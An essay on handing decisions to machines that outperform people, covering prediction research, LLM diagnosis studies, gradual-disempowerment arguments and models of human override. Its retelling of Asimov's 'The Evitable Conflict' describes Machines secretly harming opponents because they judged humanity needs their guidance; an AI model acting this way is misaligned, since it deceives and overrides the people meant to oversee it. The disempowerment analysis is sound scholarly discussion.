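# Handing decisions to machines that decide better than people

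## What it means to hand a decision to a machine

Delegation to a machine means letting its output settle a decision that a person would otherwise have made. Researchers have compared human and mechanical judgement since the 1920s, first with a simple tally of facts about parolees and lately with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In most of the tasks they chose, the mechanical method did as well as the people or better. Some people argue from that record that as machines come to decide better than people, people will let them decide, and that something may be lost even where each machine decision is the better one. The argument depends on what "let them decide" and "better" mean, and a small decision at a college shows that each can mean more than one thing.

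A college has to place a new student in remedial or regular mathematics. An adviser could read her file, talk to her and choose. Suppose the college also has a program that recommends a course based on her school grades and test scores. If the adviser considers the recommendation but decides for himself, the program's output is advice. If the recommendation goes straight to the registrar and sets her timetable, the college has delegated the decision, as some colleges now do with course placement. Under human oversight, the program places every student while a person monitors the placements and can change or stop them. If that person replaces a placement with a different one, she overrides the program.

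These terms describe what happens, whatever the college's rules call it. An adviser who formally decides every case, but has forty files to clear before lunch and signs whatever is on the screen, has in practice delegated the decisions to the machine.

A person working with the program can err through over-reliance, which is following the program when it is wrong, or under-reliance, which is rejecting it when it is right. Suppose the program places 80 of 100 students correctly. An adviser who accepts every placement makes 20 errors, all from over-reliance. A more sceptical adviser overrides ten placements, of which three were wrong and seven were right. She corrects three errors but adds seven, so she makes 24 in all, 17 from over-reliance and 7 from under-reliance. Her scepticism would have reduced the total only if she had been better at telling the wrong placements from the right ones.

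### What "outperform" claims

A machine outperforms people when it scores better than a comparison group on a stated measure for a stated task. The people in that group are usually of ordinary ability, and the claim is nearly always about an average. The result can change with the task, the measure, the comparison group, or the use of an average.

In the first comparison of expert judgement with a formula, which did better depended on how accuracy was measured. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace this comparison to 1928, when the sociologist Burgess studied 3,000 parolees from Illinois prisons. He took 21 facts about each man, such as his age and previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Prison psychiatrists also made forecasts, and Pollock's *Notes on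 Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces the hit rates for two of them. Their forecasts of success were right 85 and 80 per cent of the time, against 76 per cent for Burgess's count, but their forecasts of failure were right only 30 and 51 per cent of the time, against 69 per cent. A parole board that cared only about picking out good risks might have preferred the psychiatrists, although they had an advantage because they left doubtful cases undecided, while the count covered everyone.

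Comparison groups vary just as much. *Performance evaluation of large language models in the diagnosis of emergency* compares five language models with 15 junior emergency physicians on 154 real cases from a Chinese hospital. The junior physicians got the main diagnosis right 77.5 per cent of the time, and three of the models did so 86 to 90 per cent of the time. *Artificial intelligence vs. emergency physicians* compares three versions of ChatGPT with experts. The experts scored 92 per cent and the models 97 to 99 per cent, but the researchers saw no clear evidence that the models were better diagnosticians. The gaps in the two studies can't be compared directly because the cases differed, but any claim that a model is better than doctors needs to specify which doctors.

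A machine can be more accurate than a person on average and still be wrong in many cases where the person is right. Suppose a machine is right about 60 students in 100 and an adviser is right about 50. The adviser may be right only where the machine is also right, in which case he adds nothing. But he could also be right about as many as 40 students whom the machine gets wrong. If their errors are independent, the number is 20. We therefore can't tell from the averages alone how many students would do better under the adviser's judgement, or whether anyone could identify them in advance.

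### Better predictions and open aims

Suppose the program really does predict better than any adviser whether a student will pass the regular course. The college still has to decide what to do with the prediction. Call the student's chance of passing p. Placing her in the regular course risks a failure, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, where F is how bad the college takes a failed course to be. Placing her in the remedial course risks wasting her term, with an expected cost of p × R, where R is how bad a needless remedial term is. If correct placements cost nothing, the regular course is the better bet whenever

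p > F / (F + R).

A college that minds the two mistakes equally sends a student to the regular course when p is above one half. A college that thinks failure is twice as bad as the other mistake does so only when p is above two thirds. The two colleges therefore place a student with a 60 per cent chance of passing in different courses, based on the same prediction. More data and a better program would improve the estimate of p, but somebody still has to choose F and R.

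Somebody also has to choose what to predict, such as whether a student will pass this course or finish the degree. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), asked people to forecast the "success" of business students, which they defined as an equal mix of grades, the respect of fellow students, the prestige of the first employer, and promotions and raises two years on. A definition that left out employers would also be reasonable, but a model that ranks applicants well by the first definition may rank them badly by the second.

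The psychologist Robyn Dawes thought that people could separate deciding what matters from judging how each option measures up. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) describes how Denver chose a new police bullet in the 1970s. The police wanted a hollow-point bullet with more power to stop an attacker, their opponents called it an outlawed dum-dum, and each side brought ballistics experts to argue for or against particular bullets. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, split the question between the policymakers and the experts. The policymakers said that stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders mattered to them. The ballistics experts then rated each bullet on all three, without saying which one the city should buy. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the three equally and found a bullet that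 stopped people more effectively than the one in use and injured them less.

Denver was lucky to have a new bullet that was better than the old one in every respect. A college using a given program has to make a trade-off when it sets its cut-off, because a lower cut-off means more students fail and a higher one puts more students in a course they don't need.

### The record, from Meehl to language models

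The general claim that formulas predict better than people goes back to Paul Meehl, an American psychologist who reviewed the existing comparisons in 1954. He distinguished clinical prediction, in which a person weighs the facts informally in their head, from statistical or mechanical prediction, in which a rule combines the facts and always gives the same output for the same data. Later writers usually say he reviewed 20 studies, but Meehl's own count, which Pollock quotes, was 16 to 20, depending on how strictly one counts. In all but one of them, the statistical predictions were about as good as the clinician's or better.

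Several of those studies come from colleges. Sarbin followed 162 freshmen who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. To predict their grades, a clerk put each student's high school rank and aptitude score into an equation. Counsellors, most of them with doctorates, had the same two numbers plus further tests, a personality inventory, an eight-page form and an interview. For the men, the counsellors' forecasts correlated .35 with actual grades and the clerk's .45, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For the women, the figures were .69 and .70. Meehl called this a draw in 1954, while Grove and Meehl later treated the gap among the men as significant. Either way, the counsellors were no more accurate than the clerk, despite their extra information.

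In another of Meehl's cases, a study by Melton, fourteen counsellors forecast the grades of 543 freshmen, and eleven of them did worse than a two-variable equation. Counsellors who knew the equation's forecast before making their own still tended to be less accurate than the equation alone. That result was only borderline significant, and the counsellors were graduate students, so it is weak evidence that a college can lose accuracy by treating a good prediction as advice instead of relying on it alone.

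Meehl was more careful than he is reputed to be. He declined to generalise as strongly as Sarbin had, and complained that there was too little information in the studies about how skilled the clinicians were. He also pointed out that nearly all the studies were about predicting success in training or school, reoffending, or recovery from a major psychosis.

Dawes showed that formulas beat human judges even when no statistician has tuned their weights. His method puts every variable on a common scale, orients each one so that higher values predict a higher outcome, and adds them up with equal weights. In one study, 80 graduate students at Illinois used ten facts about each of 90 other students to predict their first-year grades, and their predictions correlated .33 on average with the actual grades. For 41 judges at Oregon given the same task, the correlation was .37, and for the equal-weight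 sum it was .60. In a separate comparison, an admissions committee's ratings correlated .19 with the faculty's later opinion of the students, while the equal-weight sum correlated .48, though only 23 students had usable committee ratings.

Dawes's explanation was that experts know what to look for but are poor at combining what they find. In one of his examples, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded specific features, and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features they had recorded did. Kuncel (2013) reaches the same conclusion from later reviews: people collect information effectively and combine it less well. So even in the studies most favorable to machines, people do a good part of the work.

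Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 studies in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000) and found mechanical prediction about 10 per cent more accurate on average. It was substantially more accurate in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis. In an earlier summary of the same studies, Grove and Meehl counted a study as favouring one side if the gap was at least as large as that between 50 and 60 per cent of cases right. By that rule, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were roughly level and 8 favoured the clinician. Those eight had nothing obvious in common, and the clinicians' experience made little difference.

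Grove's comparison was fair to the clinicians. He left out studies in which the clinicians and the formula judged different people, and in most of the studies he kept, the clinicians had all the formula's information and more. But the studies cover only health and human behaviour, and only outcomes that someone later recorded and turned into a number. Dawes conceded that these outcomes, mostly grades and diagnoses, were "short-term and unprofound", but replied that nobody had shown people doing better on deeper ones. His reply is reasonable but weak, because hardly anyone has run a study that could show this. Admissions research also has a selection problem, since it can follow only the students a college let in. And predictive accuracy doesn't measure whether the college chose the right thing to predict.

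Most of the formulas in this literature did one job each, using variables that people had picked and coded. Language models can take in clinicians' notes as written. In April 2026, *Science* published a test of one by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, which Michigan Public covered in *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). The researchers gave an OpenAI reasoning model the records of real emergency patients at several points between triage and hospital admission, with only the information available at each point. Its diagnoses were more accurate overall than those of two experienced physicians. The model also outperformed a much larger group of physicians in other parts of the study, which used published case reports and written vignettes.

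The team had posted the work in 2024 as *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), but the published title, cited in EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning*, drops the word "superhuman". That caution seems right, because the model worked from text alone, without seeing or hearing a patient, and one of the researchers, Adam Rodman, doubted that it would have done as well with the records of a month-long stay. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* goes further, calling such comparisons scientifically invalid because text-only tests make physicians compete under conditions that favor the machine. That objection is strong against a headline about AI beating doctors. It is weaker against the narrow claim that the model was better at naming a diagnosis from the written record,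 though two physicians are a small comparison group even for that. David Reich of Mount Sinai, who had no part in the study, thought the model might be "ready for prime time" but called it an open question how to bring it into clinical work in a way that improves care.

### Three questions

Suppose a machine makes some decision better than people do, by a measure that people accept. This leaves open whether people hand the decision over, whether they do so when the machine does decide better, and whether they should.

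Whether a machine decides better than people and whether people let it decide are separate questions. Dawes knew of four universities that used a linear formula to select applicants, and even those used it only for a first screening and left the final choice to people. He also recalled a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor that dropped a formula for telling neurosis from psychosis because it made obvious errors, although he knew of no clinician who had ever done better. Dietvorst and colleagues coined the term algorithm aversion for choosing a human judgement over a machine's when the machine's is at least as accurate. People can also make the opposite mistake and hand a decision to a machine that decides worse than they do. Counting how many decisions people delegate doesn't distinguish these cases without also measuring who was right.

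Pollock also records Meehl's blunt view on whether people should delegate. In a 1986 paper, Meehl argued that it is unethical to forecast something important about a student or a patient by the less accurate method and charge more for it, however much warmer that method feels to the forecaster. His argument is hard to rebut where accuracy on the stated measure is most of what matters. It supports using the program's estimate of whether the student waiting for her mathematics placement will pass. It does not settle how the college should weigh a failed course against a wasted term, or what she and her adviser might lose if they both stopped making such decisions.

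## The argument that people will let better machines decide

The argument that people will hand decisions to machines because machines decide better is almost as old as the electronic computer. Its early versions differ over what people would lose, and some don't depend on the machines deciding well.

### From Wiener to Joy

In December 1948, a Dominican friar named Dubarle reviewed *Cybernetics*, by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *Le Monde*. He imagined a governing machine that would gather data on markets and public opinion and work out the best decision for the state. He thought such a machine was some way off, because people keep changing the rules of the game as they play. He also thought the system could be stable only if a skilled player exploited a public that didn't understand what was happening, or if people had enough goodwill to refer their decisions to a privileged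 few.

Wiener quoted the review at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, his 1950 book, which he later revised. He feared that some people would use the governing machine to control everyone else, though he thought the machine was far too crude to seize control itself. He also expected people to accept machine decisions for their "superior dexterity" without asking much about the principles behind them. He thought Americans had plenty of know-how but little "know-what", his word for the ability to decide what one's purposes should be. His example was an engineer who bought an expensive player piano out of love for the mechanism, with no particular interest in the music. Wiener warned that a machine that can't learn will follow its instructions literally, and that one that can learn won't necessarily decide as its owners would have. He held the owners responsible in both cases for what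 they let the machine decide.

Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict", also from 1950, is set in a world where the handover has already happened. Four Machines run the world economy well until they seem to make small mistakes. Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, works out that the mistakes are deliberate. The Machines have been harming the people and companies that oppose them, because they concluded that humanity needs their guidance. The world's elected leader is horrified that people have lost their say in the future. Calvin answers that they never had a say, because economic and environmental forces had always decided for them, and that under the Machines they at least have peace and enough to live on.

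In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum accepted that artificial intelligence might be possible but argued that people should never let computers make important decisions, because computers would always lack compassion and wisdom. He had written ELIZA, an early program for typed conversation, and had watched people credit it with human qualities.

Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, made the argument most directly. As *The Unabomber's Ethics* recounts, he killed three people and wounded 23 with mail bombs between 1978 and 1995, then sent a manifesto to two newspapers and threatened more killings unless they published it. In the text that The Washington Post (1995) printed, he asked readers to suppose that machines could do everything better than people. As society grew more complex and machines more intelligent, he wrote, "people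 will let machines make more and more of their decisions for them", simply because the results would be better. He didn't think people would hand over power on purpose, or that machines would seize it. Eventually the decisions that kept society running would be too complex for people to make, and they would depend on the machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide". If people did keep control, he expected a tiny elite to hold it, which is close to what Wiener feared.

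The inventor Ray Kurzweil quoted the passage in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which names its author only on the next page. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, then quoted it from Kurzweil in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). One of Kaczynski's bombs had badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw "some merit in the reasoning". Joy's version has "more of their decisions" where the newspaper has "more and more of their decisions", and a few other words differ. The argument is the same in both, although the newspaper's wording makes the drift sound more gradual.

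Joy also asked the computer designer Danny Hillis about Kurzweil's forecast that people would merge with robots. Hillis said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. He seemed at peace with this, but Kaczynski also described a gradual change that people get used to. Joy then turned to his worries about technologies that can copy themselves, so his essay repeated the argument without really testing it.

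### The argument in five steps

Put together from these writers and later ones, the argument runs as follows.

1. Machines come to decide better than people.
2. People, or the organisations they work for, notice.
3. Those who delegate gain an advantage over those who don't, so delegation spreads.
4. People lose the skill to make the decisions themselves, and the ability to take them back.
5. People therefore lose control, although nobody chose to give it up.

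The first four claims are empirical, so evidence could refute any of them. The fifth is partly empirical, but it also depends on what counts as control.

The evidence since Meehl supports the first premise for many narrow tasks. Kaczynski assumed much more, that machines would do "all things better". Showing that people keep outperforming machines at some kind of decision as the machines improve would refute the premise for that kind of decision. Where people disagree about what a better decision would be, nobody can confirm or refute the premise.

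The second premise fails if people see that a machine decides better and still refuse to use it. This refusal, called algorithm aversion, is therefore the main empirical objection to the argument. But people can also delegate for other reasons, such as convenience, and hand decisions to a machine that is no better than they are. The argument as stated would then fail, but its conclusion would still hold, and people would lose control without getting better decisions.

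Kaczynski hardly needed the third premise, because he thought better results were attraction enough. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Joy also quotes, supplied the competition. In a completely free market, Moravec argued, superior robots would push the price of necessities beyond what people could pay, though governments could hold this off for a long time through taxes and rules. Competition matters because it can spread delegation even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose firms that delegate have 1 per cent of a market and grow by a factor of 1 + g each year relative to firms that don't. The ratio between the two groups starts at 1 to 99, so the delegating firms reach half the market after

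n = ln 99 / ln(1 + g) years.

With a 5 per cent advantage this takes about 94 years, and with a 20 per cent advantage about 25. It can happen even if every manager who opposed delegation at the start continues to oppose it, because their firms shrink. The premise would be false for an industry where delegating firms did no better after paying for the machines and the machines' mistakes, or where the law required the same human involvement from every firm. It is also weaker outside markets, since a public college that places its students badly doesn't usually close.

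The fourth premise covers several ways people could lose the ability to take decisions back from machines. People may be out of practice, the decisions may have become too complex, or nothing may work any more without the machine. Kaczynski wrote about complexity and dependence. Lost practice is the easiest to test, since researchers can take the machine away and see how well people decide without it. If people who had delegated for years still decided as well as before, that would be strong evidence against a loss of skill. Dependence is a matter of how much disruption switching the machine off would cause, and an organisation could show that it isn't dependent by switching the system off for a month and carrying on tolerably well.

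The conclusion that nobody chooses isn't quite true, because people do make the individual decisions. Somebody at the college signs the contract for the placement program, and somebody else decides not to replace an adviser who retires. But nobody chooses the combined effect of these decisions. If a society considered that effect as a whole and voted for it, people might still regret the result, but they would have chosen it rather than drifted into it.

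A chain of premises is less likely to hold than any single premise in it. Someone who gives each of the first four an 80 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give all four together about a 41 per cent chance. That figure isn't the chance of losing control, because people could also lose control through convenience alone.

### From people to institutions

The most developed recent version of the argument concerns institutions more than individual people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and around 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour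 for over a century. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them represented, and it would have much less reason if its taxes came from AI profits instead.

In Kaczynski's version, people lose control of the decisions they hand over, so a person who delegates nothing keeps control of her own. In the institutional version, she can lose influence anyway, because her employer and her government no longer need her. The people who run those institutions may be unable to help her, because a company that insists on strict human oversight may lose out to one that doesn't, as the reluctant managers did in the example above.

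Kulveit and colleagues add other pressures besides competition. A company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must pay payroll taxes and minimum wages for people but face few equivalent costs for machines. People also have less reason to learn a task once they expect machines to take it over. If students avoid translation for this reason, there will be fewer good translators, even if the machines disappoint. Human skill could then decline before any machine has outperformed anyone, which reverses the order of the first and fourth premises. The paper gives reasons to expect this effect but doesn't measure it.

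People's loss of economic power could be relative or absolute. In the relative case, people stay comfortable and perhaps grow richer, but machines make more and more of the economic decisions and human preferences count for less. Measures such as economic growth would still look healthy. In the absolute case, people can no longer afford land, energy or other basic resources because AI systems outbid them. The paper's most extreme claim, that this could end in human extinction, depends on the absolute case.

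One objection is that new technology has usually made people better off. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into more complex work, whereas AI may be able to do that work too. The reply is fair, but it relies on nearly the strongest form of the first premise, that machines are better than people at almost everything.

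A second objection is that people would see what was happening and stop it. The paper answers that pressure in one part of society spreads to the others. Companies that profit from replacing people will use their money to influence governments and public opinion, which makes it harder for either to restrain them. I expect this would make resistance difficult, but voters who still control a government can also use it to restrain companies, as Moravec supposed they would. The paper acknowledges that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process, which is a reason for concern but isn't evidence that the process is under way.

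*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises both this paper and a similar one by Kasirzadeh, and points out that such gradual scenarios assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires progress to continue until machines can compete with people in almost every role, though it doesn't require a sudden leap in what machines can do. If progress stalled earlier, the people doing the remaining essential work would still have bargaining power, perhaps more than before.

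Another, simpler difficulty is that retired people do little paid work, yet many democracies pay them generous pensions, so economic usefulness can't be the only thing that protects people. A defender could answer that pensioners live in countries that still depend on everyone else's work. Nobody can test that answer yet, because no society has stopped needing human labour.

### What experts have predicted

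Several surveys have asked experts what they expect, which is a poor substitute for measurement. Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency* (2023) reports the answers of 540 people surveyed in the summer of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The survey asked whether, by 2035, designers would build AI systems that let people "easily be in control of most tech-aided decision-making" relevant to their lives. Fifty-six per cent said no and 44 per cent said yes. Elon University's *Credited Responses* (2023), from the centre that ran the survey with Pew, describes the 44 per cent as people who "hope or expect" this, so some of them may have been expressing a wish.

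The split is weak evidence of what experts in general think. Pew Research Center and Elon University emailed more than 10,000 people, including interested members of the public, and heard only from those who chose to reply. The organisers warned that the results represent only the people who responded.

Pew Research Center's *Themes from those who expect tech will not be designed to allow* (2023) reports that the pessimists' most common reason was that powerful companies and governments have little incentive to give users control. Others thought that people prefer convenience, or that the technology is too complicated for users to control. The belief that machines will decide better was not among the main reasons. Most of these experts were therefore predicting a loss of control for different reasons from Kaczynski's.

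Among the optimists, Robert Atkinson, who heads a technology policy institute, argued that automated systems will on average be more accurate than people, since otherwise nobody would use them, and that people will be able to override most of them. He accepts something like the first two premises and sees little to fear. But his argument depends on people remaining able and inclined to override the systems, which contradicts the fourth premise. The futurist Jamais Cascio expected that people would most often believe they were in control while choosing from options a machine had already narrowed down. Less often, he thought, they would know they weren't in control and be content with that, having seen how badly people make complex decisions.

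Later surveys asked different questions, so they can't show whether opinion has shifted. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Graphic* (2025) summarises the views of 301 experts. Of these, 44 per cent expected AI to change people's individual agency mostly for the worse by 2035, and 29 per cent mostly for the better. For decision-making and problem-solving, 30 per cent expected mostly harm and 40 per cent mostly benefit. Better decisions with less agency is roughly what we would expect if the argument is right, though the totals don't show how many experts predicted both.

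The American public was gloomier. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *public opinion on being human in 2035* (2025) found that 49 per cent were negative and 11 per cent positive about agency, while 48 per cent were negative and 16 per cent positive about decision-making. SSRS's *public views on being human in 2035* reports that the firm surveyed 1,005 adults through a probability-based panel, so these results, unlike the experts', can represent a wider population. They still measure what people fear or hope, and the public has no special knowledge of 2035.

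*Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) reports the most recent canvassing, which closed in February 2026. Anderson and Rainie invited more than 4,000 experts, and 386 responded. The sample was again not random. Respondents worried most about loss of agency, and many wrote that most people would accept the influence of AI passively. About 56 per cent expected advanced AI to "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activities and decisions, which matches the 2022 figure only by coincidence. The question counts both film recommendations, which influence a decision, and automatic loan refusals, which make one.

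### What people can lose when each decision is better

If people do delegate as forecast, and every decision is better than the one a person would have made, it isn't obvious why anyone should mind. The usual answers are that people lose skill, responsibility, the right to contest a decision, or control over what the decisions are for, though these losses aren't equally serious.

The loss of skill is the easiest to put a number on. Suppose a college places 1,000 students a year, and its program places 80 per cent of them correctly, where its advisers would manage 70 per cent. Delegation then prevents 100 wrong placements a year. Suppose also that the advisers, out of practice, drop to 50 per cent, and that the program breaks down for one year in twenty and they have to take over. In that year the college makes 200 more mistakes than it would have made with advisers in good practice. Over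 the twenty years, delegation prevents 1,900 wrong placements and adds 200, a net reduction of 1,700.

For ordinary decisions, then, lost skill is a weak reason to refuse a better machine. It is a stronger reason where a single failure could be disastrous, or where people need the skill to notice that the machine has gone wrong. The calculation above assumes that everyone knows when the program has broken down. If it deteriorated and no adviser could tell, the bad period might last a decade instead of a year. Students also lose something when they hand over decisions they were meant to learn from, even if they never have to take over from the machine.

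Responsibility is easier to keep. A student or a superior can ask an adviser why he made a bad placement, but when a program makes one, everyone can blame the program. The communication scholar Aram Sinnreich, whom Pew Research Center quotes, suspected that part of the purpose of AI is to help powerful institutions avoid answering for their decisions. Wiener thought responsibility stays with whoever chose to delegate. A college can act on that by naming a person who answers for the placements and giving them the power to change the program, since without that power they could only take the blame.

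The right to contest a decision matters most to the people a good machine gets wrong. The program's high average accuracy doesn't help them and may even hurt them, because the more accurate the program is, the more likely any given complaint is mistaken, and the easier it becomes for the college to dismiss all complaints unread. But a student can check whether a fixed formula treated her like everyone else, which she can't do with an adviser's hunch. A machine may therefore be easier to challenge than a person, if the college discloses the rule and someone has the authority to reverse the result.

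Control over aims seems to me the most serious loss, because the record of accuracy would not reveal it. Once the program contains the college's judgement of how to weigh a failed course against a wasted term, it can apply that judgement faultlessly for years after the person who made it has left. Every placement will be the best one by that measure, even if the measure no longer suits the students. Advisers who talk to students every week may notice this. They also hear about options that nobody thought to include, such as taking the regular course with a tutor. A college can lose this knowledge, Wiener's know-what, while its know-how keeps improving.

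### Should some decisions never go to a machine?

Weizenbaum answered that important decisions should stay with people because computers lack compassion and wisdom. If he meant that this makes computers decide worse, his claim is empirical, and it is wrong for many of the tasks researchers have studied. For example, formulas without any compassion matched counsellors at forecasting grades. To justify the word "never", he needs the stronger claim that people should keep these decisions even when a machine would decide better.

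A powerful reply to this is that someone has to live with the worse decision. If a hospital refuses on principle to use a program that diagnoses more accurately than its doctors, some of its patients will go untreated for illnesses that the program would have found. Meehl's complaint about forecasters who prefer a warmer but less accurate method applies even more strongly here, because the stakes are higher.

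Weizenbaum's position can still hold in some cases despite this reply. Being accurate does not give a machine the authority to choose what makes one decision better than another. If people disagree about that, there is no correct answer for the machine to predict more accurately. It can work out the consequences of each choice, but letting it choose would only hide the disagreement.

Sometimes part of what people want is also for another person to make the decision. A student facing expulsion may want to be heard by someone who can show mercy, and may accept less consistency in exchange. But this is a reason to respect her wishes, and another student might prefer the machine because she expects people to be prejudiced against her. A patient turning down a more accurate diagnosis for herself is different from a hospital turning it down on her behalf. Weizenbaum's rule would take the choice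 away from both the patient and the hospital.

The hardest case for the reply is the one that started with Kaczynski, in which each act of delegation helps the person concerned but together they harm everyone. It would be hard to justify asking one patient to accept a worse diagnosis so that society keeps its independence. A college can ask for less, though. Suppose it leaves 50 of its 1,000 placements, chosen at random, to advisers, so that they stay in practice and can compare their results with the program's. At the accuracy rates above, the advisers will misplace 15 of those students, five more each year than the program would have. That seems reasonable if students can switch courses in the first fortnight, and much less reasonable if a mistake sets them back a year.

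## Models of a human check on a better machine

Instead of leaving placements entirely to the program, a college could have an adviser review each one and override those she thinks are wrong. She can correct the program's mistakes, but she can also override placements that were right. How good her judgment must be for her review to improve the results depends on how good the program is.

### When a check raises accuracy

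Suppose there are two courses, and the program places a share m of students correctly. The adviser wrongly overrides a share f of those correct placements, and she corrects a share c of the program's errors. A student ends up in the right course if the program was right and the adviser left it alone, or if the program was wrong and she corrected it. The accuracy of the checked program is therefore

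A = m(1 − f) + (1 − m)c.

Without the check, accuracy would be m. The check changes it by (1 − m)c − mf, which is the errors the adviser removes minus the errors she adds. So the check raises accuracy only if

c / f > m / (1 − m).

The sceptical adviser in the first example corrected three of 20 errors and spoiled seven of 80 correct placements. The ratio of these two rates, c/f, was about 1.7, but it had to be more than 4 for her to correct more placements than she spoiled.

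A better adviser might correct 30 per cent of the errors and wrongly override only 10 per cent of the correct placements. With the same program, she removes six errors per 100 students and adds eight, so accuracy falls from 80 to 78 per cent. If the college then buys a program that is right 95 per cent of the time, and she becomes much more careful, wrongly overriding only 2 per cent of correct placements while still correcting 30 per cent of errors, accuracy still falls, from 95 to 94.6 per cent. The ratio of her correction rate to her wrongful override rate has risen from 3 to 15, but the ratio she needs to break even has risen from 4 to 19. With the old program, the same care would have raised accuracy from 80 to 84.4 per cent.

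With two courses, the condition means that more than half of her overrides must be right. A college can check this from its overrides alone if it can find out which were right. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) applies the same accounting to overriding a majority vote, but also counts overrides that replace one wrong answer with another, which is possible with three or more options. Such overrides leave accuracy unchanged, so a checker can then help even if fewer than half of her overrides are right.

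The formula is true by definition and doesn't depend on how people think. It is risky, though, to assume that c and f stay the same when the program or the adviser's working conditions change. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a test on 122 items where the AI had low confidence and got 46 right. One form of assistance that showed people the AI's outputs raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the items the AI got right and by 5.3 points on the items it got wrong, though the smaller gain could easily have been chance. Such help may make people better at accepting correct answers without making them much better at spotting wrong ones, but the set of items was small and unusually hard.

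The college can also choose which placements the adviser checks. Suppose the 95 per cent program is right about 99 per cent of students in four fifths of cases and about 79 per cent in the remaining fifth, and it can tell the two groups apart. An adviser who corrects 30 per cent of errors and wrongly overrides 5 per cent of correct placements would lower overall accuracy to about 91.8 per cent if she checked everyone. If she checked only the uncertain fifth, she would raise it to about 95.5 per cent. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) similarly found that, in fact-checking, using human ratings for cases where the AI was less confident gave more accurate results than using the AI's ratings throughout. This only works if the program's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, because the adviser never sees the files of students about whom the program is confident but wrong.

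### When errors differ in cost

A check can be worth having even if it lowers average accuracy, because the errors it removes may be worse than the ones it adds. Let L be the average cost of an error the adviser corrects, and K the average cost of one she adds. Ignoring the cost of her time, the check is worth having if

c / f > [m / (1 − m)] × (K / L).

Among 1,000 students, the careful adviser checking the 95 per cent program corrects 15 errors and adds 19. Her check does more good than harm if the errors she corrects are on average more than about 1.27 times as bad as the ones she adds. If she only moves students from the regular course to the remedial one, each correct override prevents a failed course, and each wrong one puts a student through a needless remedial term. If the college considers a failed course twice as bad as a needless term, she prevents the equivalent of 30 needless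 terms and causes 19.

The college could get some of the same benefit without an adviser by changing the program's cut-off. If the cut-off is one half when it should be two thirds for this college, an adviser who leans towards the remedial course is partly making up for a badly set program. She should therefore be compared with a program that has the right cut-off. She can still do better than that program if she has information it lacks, for example that a student earned her good grades before a two-year break from mathematics.

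The case for a check is strongest where a few of the possible errors would be disastrous. An adviser who adds 19 ordinary errors but prevents one that is 20 times as bad has done more good than harm. But a college may wait years to see such an error, so it will have little evidence that the adviser can catch one.

Checking also takes time. If the time for each check is worth t, checking is worthwhile for the college only when (1 − m)cL − mfK is greater than t. As m approaches 1, fewer errors remain, so checking eventually stops being worth the time even if the adviser never wrongly overrides the program, unless the remaining errors become more serious.

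### A supervisor who has to find out whether the machine is better

These calculations assume that somebody knows how accurate the machine is. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models a supervisor who has to find out while doing the job. In its example, a doctor decides, for one patient after another, whether to perform a biopsy. She forms her own opinion and sees the machine's recommendation. The machine is either better or worse than she is, and she starts with an estimate of the chance that it is better. For each patient she combines the two opinions, giving the machine's more weight the more she trusts it, and performs the biopsy if the chance that the patient needs one is high enough.

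After a biopsy, the doctor learns whether the machine was right and revises her trust in it by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Without a biopsy, she learns nothing and her trust stays the same. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this verification bias. When she overrules the machine's recommendation to do a biopsy, she never finds out whether the patient needed one.

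An invented example shows how this can mislead her. Suppose a better machine would flag 90 per cent of the patients who need a biopsy and 10 per cent of those who don't, while a worse one would flag 80 and 20 per cent. The doctor's own judgement falls in between, at 85 and 15 per cent. Of 1,000 patients, 100 need a biopsy. The machine is the better one and the doctor trusts it, so she biopsies the 180 patients it flags, of whom 90 need a biopsy and 90 don't. Each correct flag multiplies by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, the odds that the machine is the better one, and each false alarm multiplies those odds by 0.1/0.2, or one half. Since there are as many false alarms as correct flags, the odds fall and she soon stops trusting the machine.

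She never counts the patients who had no biopsy, and counting them would have changed her mind. The machine spared 810 patients a biopsy they didn't need, while a worse machine would have spared only 720.

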